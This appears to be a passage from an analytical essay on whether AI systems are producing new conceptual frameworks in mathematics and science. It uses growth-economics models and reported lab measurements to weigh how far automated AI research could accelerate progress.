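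The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting of quantum mechanics, maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. A rotation of ordinary space does this with its axis. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, giving an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. Per Enflo had found operators like this in other infinite-dimensional spaces in the 1970s, but the question was still open for Hilbert space.

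A counterexample is a new construction that has to satisfy the old definitions. It could still become a useful element if mathematicians build other things from it. For the other two results, a successful Lean check doesn't show whether the method was original, because Lean accepts both routine and ingenious arguments.

### Proofs without understanding

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object to calling such things proofs. They write that for most of history, people could prove a theorem only if they grasped the ideas that made it true, and could then pass those ideas on. A reader who follows a proof has reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word, but nobody can follow 17 million lines this way.

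This is a fair complaint about the Riemann proof as Alpöge released it. It is much weaker against AI proofs in general, since number theorists explained the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks. Understanding can also come later, but until it does, no one can tell whether a proof contains a new idea. This limits what the autumn's results can show about AI's originality.

The mathematician Terence Tao wants to shift effort towards supplying that understanding. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides solving a problem into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI is speeding up the first two, so proofs will accumulate faster than people can absorb them. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and rewriting.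 He considers the last stage the most valuable, and points out that AI systems learned mathematics from the theories people had produced that way.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* mostly leaves aside where theories come from. Tao regards theory building as a separate activity that is at least as important as problem solving and needs its own analysis. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) stresses that Tao's stages describe what happens to a claim after someone makes it. Still, rewriting a proof can produce new concepts. Newton and Leibniz could calculate with derivatives in the seventeenth century, but mathematicians settled on the modern definition of a limit only in the nineteenth, while trying to explain why the calculations worked. Alpöge expects something similar for primes. McBurnett quotes him as saying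 that difficulty in a proof is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment".

AI proofs may also be hard to follow because they combine earlier results in unfamiliar ways. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares the earlier results that AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* rely on. The AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human ones, and AI and human proofs diverged more often on complex propositions. Even when an AI proof looks strange to a human reader, it is still a new combination of Euclid's propositions.

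### Hypotheses that scientists rated

Ideas outside mathematics usually can't be checked quickly, so researchers have asked experts to judge them. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the puzzle and background from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, with the original hypotheses removed. The models proposed hypotheses, and the scientists who wrote the preprints rated them for novelty, feasibility and probability. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

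Every model was less likely than the human authors to predict that an expected effect is absent. The authors did so in only 0.8 per cent of papers, and in nine out of ten of those cases no model did. Such predictions matter more for new frameworks than their frequency suggests. For example, before physicists could give up the ether, somebody had to suppose that the Earth's motion through it would not affect any measurement.

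Older chat models tended to converge on similar hypotheses, but models that reason at length before answering produced hypotheses about as varied as the human authors' own. The scientists were cautious in deciding which hypotheses to pursue. They gave a hypothesis's probability about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty, and they preferred ideas close to their own.

Bao and colleagues' study can't show that AI hypotheses are less novel than human ones, because the scientists didn't rate one another's ideas for comparison. It also started from puzzles that people had already identified, so it couldn't test whether a model would notice a puzzle on its own, which is how Einstein's work on gravity began.

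A smaller experiment did compare AI proposals with human ones. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues had language technology researchers judge proposals, 49 in each group, without knowing who had written them. The AI proposals scored higher for novelty, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recounts. But an idea can look novel because nobody has yet found out why it won't work. When Si and colleagues later had experts carry out some of the ideas, the scores of the AI ideas fell further than those of the human ones.

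### A society of 936 agents

In a study published in November 2026, AI agents carried out whole research projects. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms. People chose the topics and provided the computers, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models.

In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), two AI judges, both Gemini models, compared 202 of these studies with matched human preprints. They scored the agents' work about 2 points higher out of 10 for rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. The novelty scores may be biased, because Bao and colleagues found that AI judges rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the human authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 with one model and 6.67 to 4.36 with another. Those two models date from 2025, and the Gemini models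 may not share their bias. If they do, the real gap in novelty is wider than 0.39.

A second comparison produced the finding behind Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026). It covered continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones:

| | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
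| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents diagnosed a fault in a small test system they had built and stopped there. But the human papers had all been accepted at leading conferences, which reject most submissions and ask reviewers to look for originality, while the agent studies had not been selected this way. The laboratories also gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, so an agent had less reason to find a successful method than a student who needs a publication. These differences probably explain part of the gap. I would be surprised if they explained all of it, since the preprints, which had not been selected either, also scored higher for novelty than the agents' work.

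Even the human figure of 90 per cent is a poor measure of new frameworks, because a new benchmark or metric counts towards it. The agents' behaviour as a group is more suggestive. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring.

### A narrower range of topics

Human scientists who use AI may also be concentrating on a narrower range of topics. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers in a study published in *Nature* in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-assisted research covered a 4.63 per cent smaller range of topics than research done without AI. Hao and colleagues measured the range by using a program that places papers with similar content close together, then comparing how widely the two groups of papers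 spread.

The narrowing could come from AI or from the people who choose where to use it. Machine learning works best with plenty of data, so a biologist who wants to use it has a reason to pick proteins with thousands of known structures over an organism that hardly anyone has studied. The scientist's choice of problem would then cause the narrowing, without AI generating any of the ideas. This explanation is likely for most of the period, since the papers go back to 1980 and most appeared before language models could generate hypotheses.

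The evidence from recent years is mixed. Bao and colleagues found that the spread of ideas across 39 million papers contracted by 4.63 per cent after the release of ChatGPT, which fits their finding that older chat models converged on similar ideas. But the reasoning models they tested were as varied as people, so narrowness isn't built into language models. The scientists they studied preferred probable, familiar hypotheses, which would narrow the range of ideas even if the models' suggestions were diverse. The effects of the models' suggestions and the scientists' preferences are also hard to separate, because a tool that makes some problems much easier to study changes which choices are sensible. Whatever the cause, the contraction is small, and the range of topics can narrow without any loss of new concepts within them.

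### Why a solved problem is weak evidence of a new framework

New combinations of existing ideas are easy to find among AI's research results. Specialists judge the quasi-Riemann proof to be one, and biology has simpler examples. In 2025 Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, proposed treating a common form of blindness, dry macular degeneration, with ripasudil, a drug already used in Japan for glaucoma. The new part was the link between the drug and the disease.

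Some AI results may also be new elements for later research to combine. In 2023 Google DeepMind predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found little that was at once novel, credible and useful, partly because many entries were small variations on known compounds. A predicted crystal becomes an element that others can use only when someone makes it and finds out what it does. The operator in the invariant subspace paper is a better candidate, because a mathematical object doesn't have to be physically made before others can use it.

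None of these results has yet given a field a new conceptual framework. We would expect this from how people chose the problems, whatever the systems are capable of. Riemann's question came with its terms already defined and a clear standard for an answer. AI companies favour such problems because success is easy to demonstrate, and Tao adds that they announce their successes but not their failures. There is no comparable way to prove that a system has invented a fruitful definition.

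In principle, a mathematical problem that has been posed and has a proof can be solved without new concepts. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that an algorithm working through every possible proof in a fixed formal system will eventually reach a proof of any provable statement. The search would usually take far longer than the age of the universe, which is why people need concepts to shorten it. But a definition in such a system is only an abbreviation, and any proof can be written out without it. Rubinstein's checks show that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it is true, but uninformative, to call the proof a combination of those axioms.

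A new framework could therefore be among the nearly 1.5 million definitions, theorems and other declarations that the Riemann proof uses, and the checkers would not detect it. People would recognise it only by using it on other problems. The company Axiom has already extended the proof's method to further families of number systems, relying on three published theorems that it has not formalised. This shows that the method is useful beyond its first problem, but not that it is a new framework, since an efficient new technique could be extended in the same way.

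Specialists had expected even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts, and they were wrong, so combining existing ideas may solve other problems that seem to need a new framework. A solution without new concepts is also poor evidence for several critics' claim that AI can't create them, because the problem may not have needed any.

The history of the quintic equation shows how solving a problem can differ from creating a framework. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree using only arithmetic and roots. A few years later Évariste Galois studied the ways an equation's solutions can be rearranged, and used them to explain which equations such formulas can solve. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* observes that mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework transformed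 algebra. Galois died in 1832, but his main paper appeared only in 1846, so someone listing solved problems in 1840 would have credited Abel with the quintic and had no reason to mention Galois.

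## What does the evidence on slowdown imply for automated research?

AI systems have so far solved problems mostly by combining known ideas. How much this can speed up progress depends on how quickly each advance makes the next one harder. If difficulty rises fast, even an enormous increase in research effort brings only a temporary boost. If it rises slowly, AI systems that improve the technology they run on could keep accelerating progress.

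### When would progress accelerate?

Growth economists describe this with the equation

g = δ S^λ A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of a technology, A is its current level, S is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. Agrawal and colleagues keep it between 0 and 1 because some researchers duplicate one another's discoveries. With λ = 0.5, quadrupling effort only doubles the growth rate. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 1 and constant effort, the growth rate halves each time the technology doubles.

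The number of human researchers depends only loosely on A. But suppose AI systems do all the research, and the amount they do grows in proportion to A. Then we can replace S with A, apart from a constant, and g is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If the two are equal, the growth rate is constant, and if β is greater, each doubling of A takes longer than the one before.

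Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and estimated β by comparing the fall in research productivity with the rise in the technology. They got 0.2 for computer chips and 3.1 for the American economy, which lead to opposite predictions:

| | β | Research effort needed to keep growth steady when A doubles | Change in the growth rate if A and S both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much | rises by 74% |
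| US economy | 3.1 | 8.6 times as much | falls by 77% |

A lower λ would not change either prediction, because the same history would also imply a lower β. Both predictions depend on whether the technology has grown faster than research effort. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. In the whole economy, research effort doubled more than four times, but productivity doubled less than twice.

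Neither value of β is a fixed property of its field. Fort and colleagues object that economists can match any history by choosing a different β for each period and industry. The chip figures also can't be taken literally, because they imply that a fully automated loop starting at one doubling every two years would produce infinitely many transistors in less than four years. Something the equation leaves out would have to stop this growth.

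### Computing power and experiments

For chips, the missing part is mostly factories. A better design doesn't add to anyone's computing power until a manufacturer has built the chips, and a new plant takes years to build. The assumption about S is most plausible for AI software. If A is the efficiency of the software, doubling A immediately lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers.

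But those researchers also need computers for their experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend towards systems that design their own successors, "given enough compute". Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of labour and experiments, so that the two matter equally. Quadrupling the number of AI researchers without adding experiments then only doubles the effort. If labour grows in proportion to A while experiments stay fixed, S grows like the square root of A, and growth accelerates only if λ/2 is greater than β. Chips would still pass this test, but a field with λ = 1 and β = 0.7 would pass only the original one.

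If labour and experiments are harder to substitute for each other than that, a shortage of computing power could stop the loop. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They found that the two were easy to substitute in one version of their model, but hardly substitutable in another, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. We can't tell from their data which version is right.

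OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that new security rules in August restricted where staff could run Astra, the company's most advanced model. The computing power allocated to training experiments on models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week, but experiments on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. If researchers had been short of things to test, more of the machines would probably have stood idle. This fits Weitzman's view that the capacity to process ideas is what limits growth, although some of the substitute experiments may have been less useful than the originals.

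### Estimates for AI software

Estimates of whether AI software research would pass the test vary widely. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group, put the ratio of λ to β between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. A ratio above 1 means acceleration, so their range allows for either a runaway loop or one that fades.

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is much more sceptical. He calculates that the loop by which AI improves itself would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. As of September 2026, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but he asked for better data.

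More data came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff had worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They tracked how the company's models, including unreleased ones, scored on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

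Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

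If AI progress has doubled in speed, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI progress comes from more computing power and better software. If each used to contribute half, and computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If labour and experiments matter equally for software, tripling its rate of improvement takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

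Others have made different guesses about how much faster researchers must work to double progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests about 5 times and cites a model that implies about 8 times. It also quotes an earlier estimate from Anthropic that implies around 40 times. The guesses differ because nobody has measured how far labour can replace experiments.

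Even if the doubling were certain, it would not show that λ is greater than β. A one-off increase in S raises the growth rate whatever the value of β, but the growth rate then drifts down again if β is large. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to see whether better software keeps raising the rate of progress without faster growth in computing power. One year of faster progress is too short to show that. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a runaway loop may be hard to detect, or to rule out in advance.

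### If AI supplies only recombination

The equation treats all research effort as one thing. Suppose instead that research needs two kinds of work, and that AI can do only one of them. Let F be the amount of work on conceptual frameworks and R the amount of recombination, and let the output of research be

1 / (0.1/F + 0.9/R)

When F and R are both 1, output is 1. Doubling frameworks (F) then raises output by only 5 per cent, while doubling recombination (R) raises it by 82 per cent. If R grows while F stays at 1, the term 0.9/R shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1/0.1, so even unlimited recombination raises output only tenfold. When R is 100, output is 9.2, and doubling R again adds only about 4 per cent, while doubling F adds 85 per cent.

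The result is completely different if recombination can replace work on frameworks. In that case output might be 0.1F + 0.9R, which has no upper limit. An intermediate formula is F^0.1 × R^0.9, where more recombination always helps but by less and less:

| R, with F = 1 | Each needs the other | Intermediate | Each can replace the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
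| 100 | 9.2 | 63 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 501 | 900 |

The three formulas give similar results at first and then diverge, so early gains from automated research are poor evidence of which one is right.

The same problem affects the evidence from Anthropic. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers what happens if coding gets faster but researchers' other work does not. If the other work used to take half of their time and nothing can replace it, even infinitely fast coding can at most double their output. If the same limit applies to labour and experiments, software progress can never be more than twice as fast as before. Total progress can then never be more than one and a half times as fast if software used to contribute half of it. The limit on total progress is near the bottom of METR's range, so the measured acceleration fits both Cotra's model, which has no ceiling, and a model in which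 Anthropic is already close to its ceiling.

Which formula suits frameworks and recombination probably depends on the task. By adding enough circles upon circles, an astronomer could have made Ptolemy's system match the observed position of every planet as closely as anyone liked. Recombination could therefore have replaced Copernicus's and Newton's frameworks for matching observations, but not for calculating the path of a spacecraft, because the circles describe only planets that someone has already observed. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a more recent case where combining known ideas was enough, although specialists had expected to need new concepts.

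The ceiling of ten also assumes that F stays at 1. Researchers whom AI replaced in recombination could work on frameworks instead. If that doubled F, the ceiling would rise to twenty. But F might not double, because many of these researchers would be less good at this work, and several might come up with the same framework.

The effect of a tenfold increase in research depends on β. Suppose productivity is growing by 1 per cent a year when research output rises tenfold and stays there. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, as for the economy as a whole, growth jumps to 10 per cent, then falls back to 1 per cent over 29 years. Productivity slightly more than doubles in that time, a gain that would take 74 years at a steady 1 per cent. If β were 0.2, as for chips, growth would not return to its old rate until the technology had improved 100,000-fold, so a ceiling on recombination would hardly matter for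 a long time in such a field.

### Many small innovations or a few large ones?

The weight of 0.1 on frameworks is only an illustration, and the economist Robin Hanson would probably choose a lower one. In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and in many blog posts since, Hanson has argued that most progress comes from many small innovations, and that large insights are rare and contribute little of the total. He expects AI to improve the way factories and cities do, as people solve thousands of separate problems. He later pointed out that citations are spread among papers in much the same way in every field, so there is no obvious reason for computer science to depend unusually heavily on a few big ideas.

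If the weight on frameworks were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the ceiling would be a hundredfold. Hanson himself concludes, less dramatically, that if progress consists of many small improvements by many people, no single laboratory is likely to leap ahead of everyone else, because it would have to make most of those improvements itself. AI could still speed up the whole process, as long as it can supply many small improvements.

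Yudkowsky argued that a few deep insights can matter far more than their number suggests. Human brains are structured much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. In his view, this shows that a modest change in design can have enormous effects.

The history of AI software offers more direct evidence. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues studied an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of training AI systems between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations in small experiments and found that the ones they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from a single change, the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the system, so small experiments had understated it.

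This counts against Hanson, at least for AI software in that period. Automated research may also need large experiments as well as clever ideas, since a system that tested only small models might have missed the transformer's main advantage. The transformer was largely a combination of known parts. Its central component, attention, lets a network weigh the relevance of different words, and researchers had been using it in translation systems since 2014. A rare and very valuable innovation therefore doesn't have to be a new conceptual framework, and an AI system limited to recombination might still make a few enormous advances.

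Counting small innovations can also make conceptual frameworks look less valuable than they are. Engineers made thousands of small improvements to transistors and light-emitting diodes. These would make up nearly all the progress in a count, even though many of them relied on the quantum theory of solids. If frameworks mostly raise the value of later recombination, we can infer little from their share of past innovations about how far recombination could go without new frameworks.

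### What does each cause of a slowdown predict?

The causes of falling research productivity differ in how much AI could do about them. If one of them explains most of the fall, it should leave recognisable signs as automated research expands:

| Main cause | Effect of more automated research | Expected signs |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion of easy ideas | a temporary boost, then rising costs again | older fields need ever more computing power for each gain, until a new element or framework arrives |
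| Burden of knowledge | a large and lasting boost | more advances that join distant fields, and more major results from very small teams |
| Crowded fields | more results but few additional major advances, unless AI also helps people choose among them | unread papers pile up, and progress is fastest where a machine can check the answer |
| Weak commercial uptake | more inventions but little extra growth | patents and discoveries increase much faster than productivity |

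Of the possible causes of the slowdown, exhaustion of ideas is the least favourable for automated research, because AI systems face the same laws of nature as human researchers. They can search a field faster, but that also exhausts it sooner. Agrawal and colleagues point out that AI could still help people avoid dead ends by making better predictions, since what people can discover later depends on which path they take now.

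Some of the measured decline in research productivity comes from changes in the researchers rather than from ideas getting harder to find. If Ekerdt and Wu are right that the average ability of researchers roughly halved as the profession grew, this need not happen with AI systems, since every copy of a model is as able as the original. But removing that factor of two from the 41-fold fall in the economy's research productivity reduces β only from 3.1 to about 2.5, which is still far above λ.

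Of the possible causes of the slowdown, the burden of knowledge is the most favourable for automated research. A person needs decades to learn two fields well, whereas one model can learn from the literature of nearly all of them, and its owners can copy it in minutes. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude extended the quasi-Riemann result to a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof draws on more number theory than almost any one person knows, as we would expect if the burden had been the main obstacle. People who need to understand the results still face that burden. If the next advance depends on their understanding, automation will speed up research less.

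There are already signs of crowding. The day after OpenAI announced its 377 mathematical results, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument, and it revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Finding such errors within a day is a good outcome, and computer-checked proofs avoid them. New theories in biology or economics can't be checked this way, so if AI systems wrote thousands of them, a good one could easily go unnoticed.

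Weak uptake would matter most outside the AI companies. In *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank where one of Fort's co-authors works, applies Fort and colleagues' results to AI. Like them, it suspects that ideas now spread less well between firms. It adds that slower labour force growth may have reduced the number of new firms, and that established companies may use political connections to hold back competitors. Automating research would not remove any of these obstacles.

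Fort and colleagues' figures even support the opposite conclusion about acceleration. In their version of the equation, the number of new ideas per unit of research is δA^(1 − β). They found that patents per research dollar rose while the stock of patents grew. If patents are a fair count of ideas and δ has not changed, then β must be below 1, and with λ = 1 the supply of inventions could accelerate. But someone has to pay for the additional AI research. If inventions don't raise output, there won't be enough money for it, and S will stop growing in proportion to A.

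AI companies partly avoid this problem because they use their own research. When Anthropic finds a better way to train models, it can use the method in its next model without persuading another firm to adopt it. A research feedback loop inside one company could therefore run quickly even while the wider economy grows slowly.

### How much AI research do AI systems do?

In its September report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. People still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours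 needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use of the agents grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of what they wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. The same happens in the two-input illustration when R grows and F doesn't.

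In November the company published a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), with new estimates of how often agents finish a task without help. Anthropic had published a different measure in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it and how the company allocates its computing power.

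| Measure | Early 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI: success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic: share of AI research and development that Claude leads | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

The two companies' percentages are not comparable. OpenAI counts successes among the tasks its researchers chose to delegate. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of delegated tasks changed over the period, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the improvement. Performance also varied widely between tasks. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running finished models (Efosa Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

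IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude now leads 26 per cent of internal AI research") describes how Anthropic tries to measure AI's contribution to all of its AI research, whether or not anyone delegated the work to AI. In July, the company extracted about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages and grouped them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI did. To "lead" a task, Claude must complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. A model that rates its own contribution may be biased, but a constant bias could not explain why the share Claude led rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months.

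If the 26 per cent of the work that Claude leads took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the same people could do about 35 per cent more, which would not by itself double the speed of progress. For an acceleration as large as METR estimates, Claude would also need to speed up much of the other work, which is possible given how much of it is collaborative.

Most of these figures describe R more than F. Monitoring a training run or repairing code does not require a new concept, and neither company reports a category for work on new frameworks. The closest evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude's choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This improvement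 is relevant because Shalyt and colleagues think selection is the main obstacle for AI systems in physics. But an experiment gives results within days, so choosing the next one is much easier to learn than choosing an unpopular idea that may take ten years to prove useful.

The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. These insights improved an existing method, and nothing suggests that they changed the field's basic concepts. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement, although one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.
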